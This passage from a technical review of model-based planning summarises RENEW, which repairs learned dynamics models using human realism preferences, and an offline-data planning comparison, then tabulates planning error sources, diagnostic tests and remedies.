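Real trials may be too dangerous, but people can often see that a predicted video is impossible. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes repairing models whose errors a planner has exploited by showing people two simulated sequences and asking which is more realistic. Asking which sequence is better at the task could make the fault worse, because people might prefer one in which the robot reaches its goal sooner by passing through a wall.

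For a sequence σ, let ℓ(σ) be the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to its transitions. Training treats the probability that a person prefers σ₀ to σ₁ as

1 / (1 + e^(ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₀)))

and adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences likely. If a person prefers the sequence that respects the wall, training makes its transitions more probable relative to those that pass through it. RENEW saves labels by starting the sequences mostly from states where an ensemble disagrees.

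In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%. The same number of labels for sequences with randomly chosen starting states raised it to 93.2%. Learning a model from preferences alone took about a million labels to match 1,000 recorded transitions.

A program with access to the true dynamics, rather than a person, supplied the labels in these experiments, and it made no mistakes. The researchers measured prediction error and disagreement but not whether a planner performed better with the repaired model. The method is also unlikely to correct confounding, because disagreement would not lead to any questions about the forest. A video of someone happily hugging a teddy bear is also realistic, and the error is in how often the model predicts it.

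### When planning from recordings works

Planning from a fixed data set can work very well under the right conditions. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 23 data sets from simulated navigation tasks to compare a planner with five methods that learn a policy directly. The planner searches in a learned model that predicts compressed summaries of images. It replans at every step and adds a penalty when the networks in an ensemble disagree.

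In a task with two rooms joined by a door, the planner reached 97.8% of its goals with plentiful data. It still reached almost 80% with only a few thousand recorded steps, fewer than any other method needed. It was also the only method to do well in mazes with new layouts. Changing the sign of the planner's objective was enough to make the agent avoid a place instead of going there.

These data came from agents that moved in randomly chosen directions, and the images showed the agent and all the walls. Nothing hidden influenced the actions, and the records contained many alternatives. Coverage still mattered, because the planner's success rate fell to 34.4% when no recorded path passed through the door. Another method, which learns how many steps apart two states are, still reached every goal, so the remaining data contained enough information to solve the task, but the planner failed to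 use it.

### Errors, tests and remedies

No single test or remedy covers every fault. The table lists the main sources of error with the tests most likely to reveal them.

| Source of error | Tests that reveal it | Remedies that reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information influenced the recorded actions | Carry out actions chosen without that information and compare predicted with actual results | Record what the decision-maker saw, or an agent's intended action, and adjust for it; randomise and mark some actions; use worst-case bounds |
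| The agent can change an indicator without changing the outcome | Change the indicator first, then carry out the rest of the plan | Include the agent's recent actions in the model's input; collect data in which someone changes the indicator |
| The data contain few alternative actions | Change the action in a fixed situation; add detours; measure disagreement between networks | Record the results of altered or random actions; penalise uncertainty; stay close to recorded behaviour |
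| The data leave out failures | Measure how many real failures the model predicts, and how many false alarms it gives | Add failures and matching successes; reweight the records if the selection rate is known |
| A sequence model treats its own action as evidence | Compare its predicted success after its own actions with the actual rate | Let an expert label situations the model reaches; train on its own attempts with real outcomes |
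| A sequence model imitates lucky results | Compare the requested return with the actual return | Condition on average returns that luck does not affect |
| Search selects overestimated plans | Compare predicted and actual returns as the number of plans grows | Compare fewer plans; replan often; penalise uncertainty; retrain on the results of real plans |
| The planner scores steps it never carries out | Keep the model fixed and vary the scoring step and the replanning interval | Score the part of the plan that the agent carries out, or add up costs along the way |
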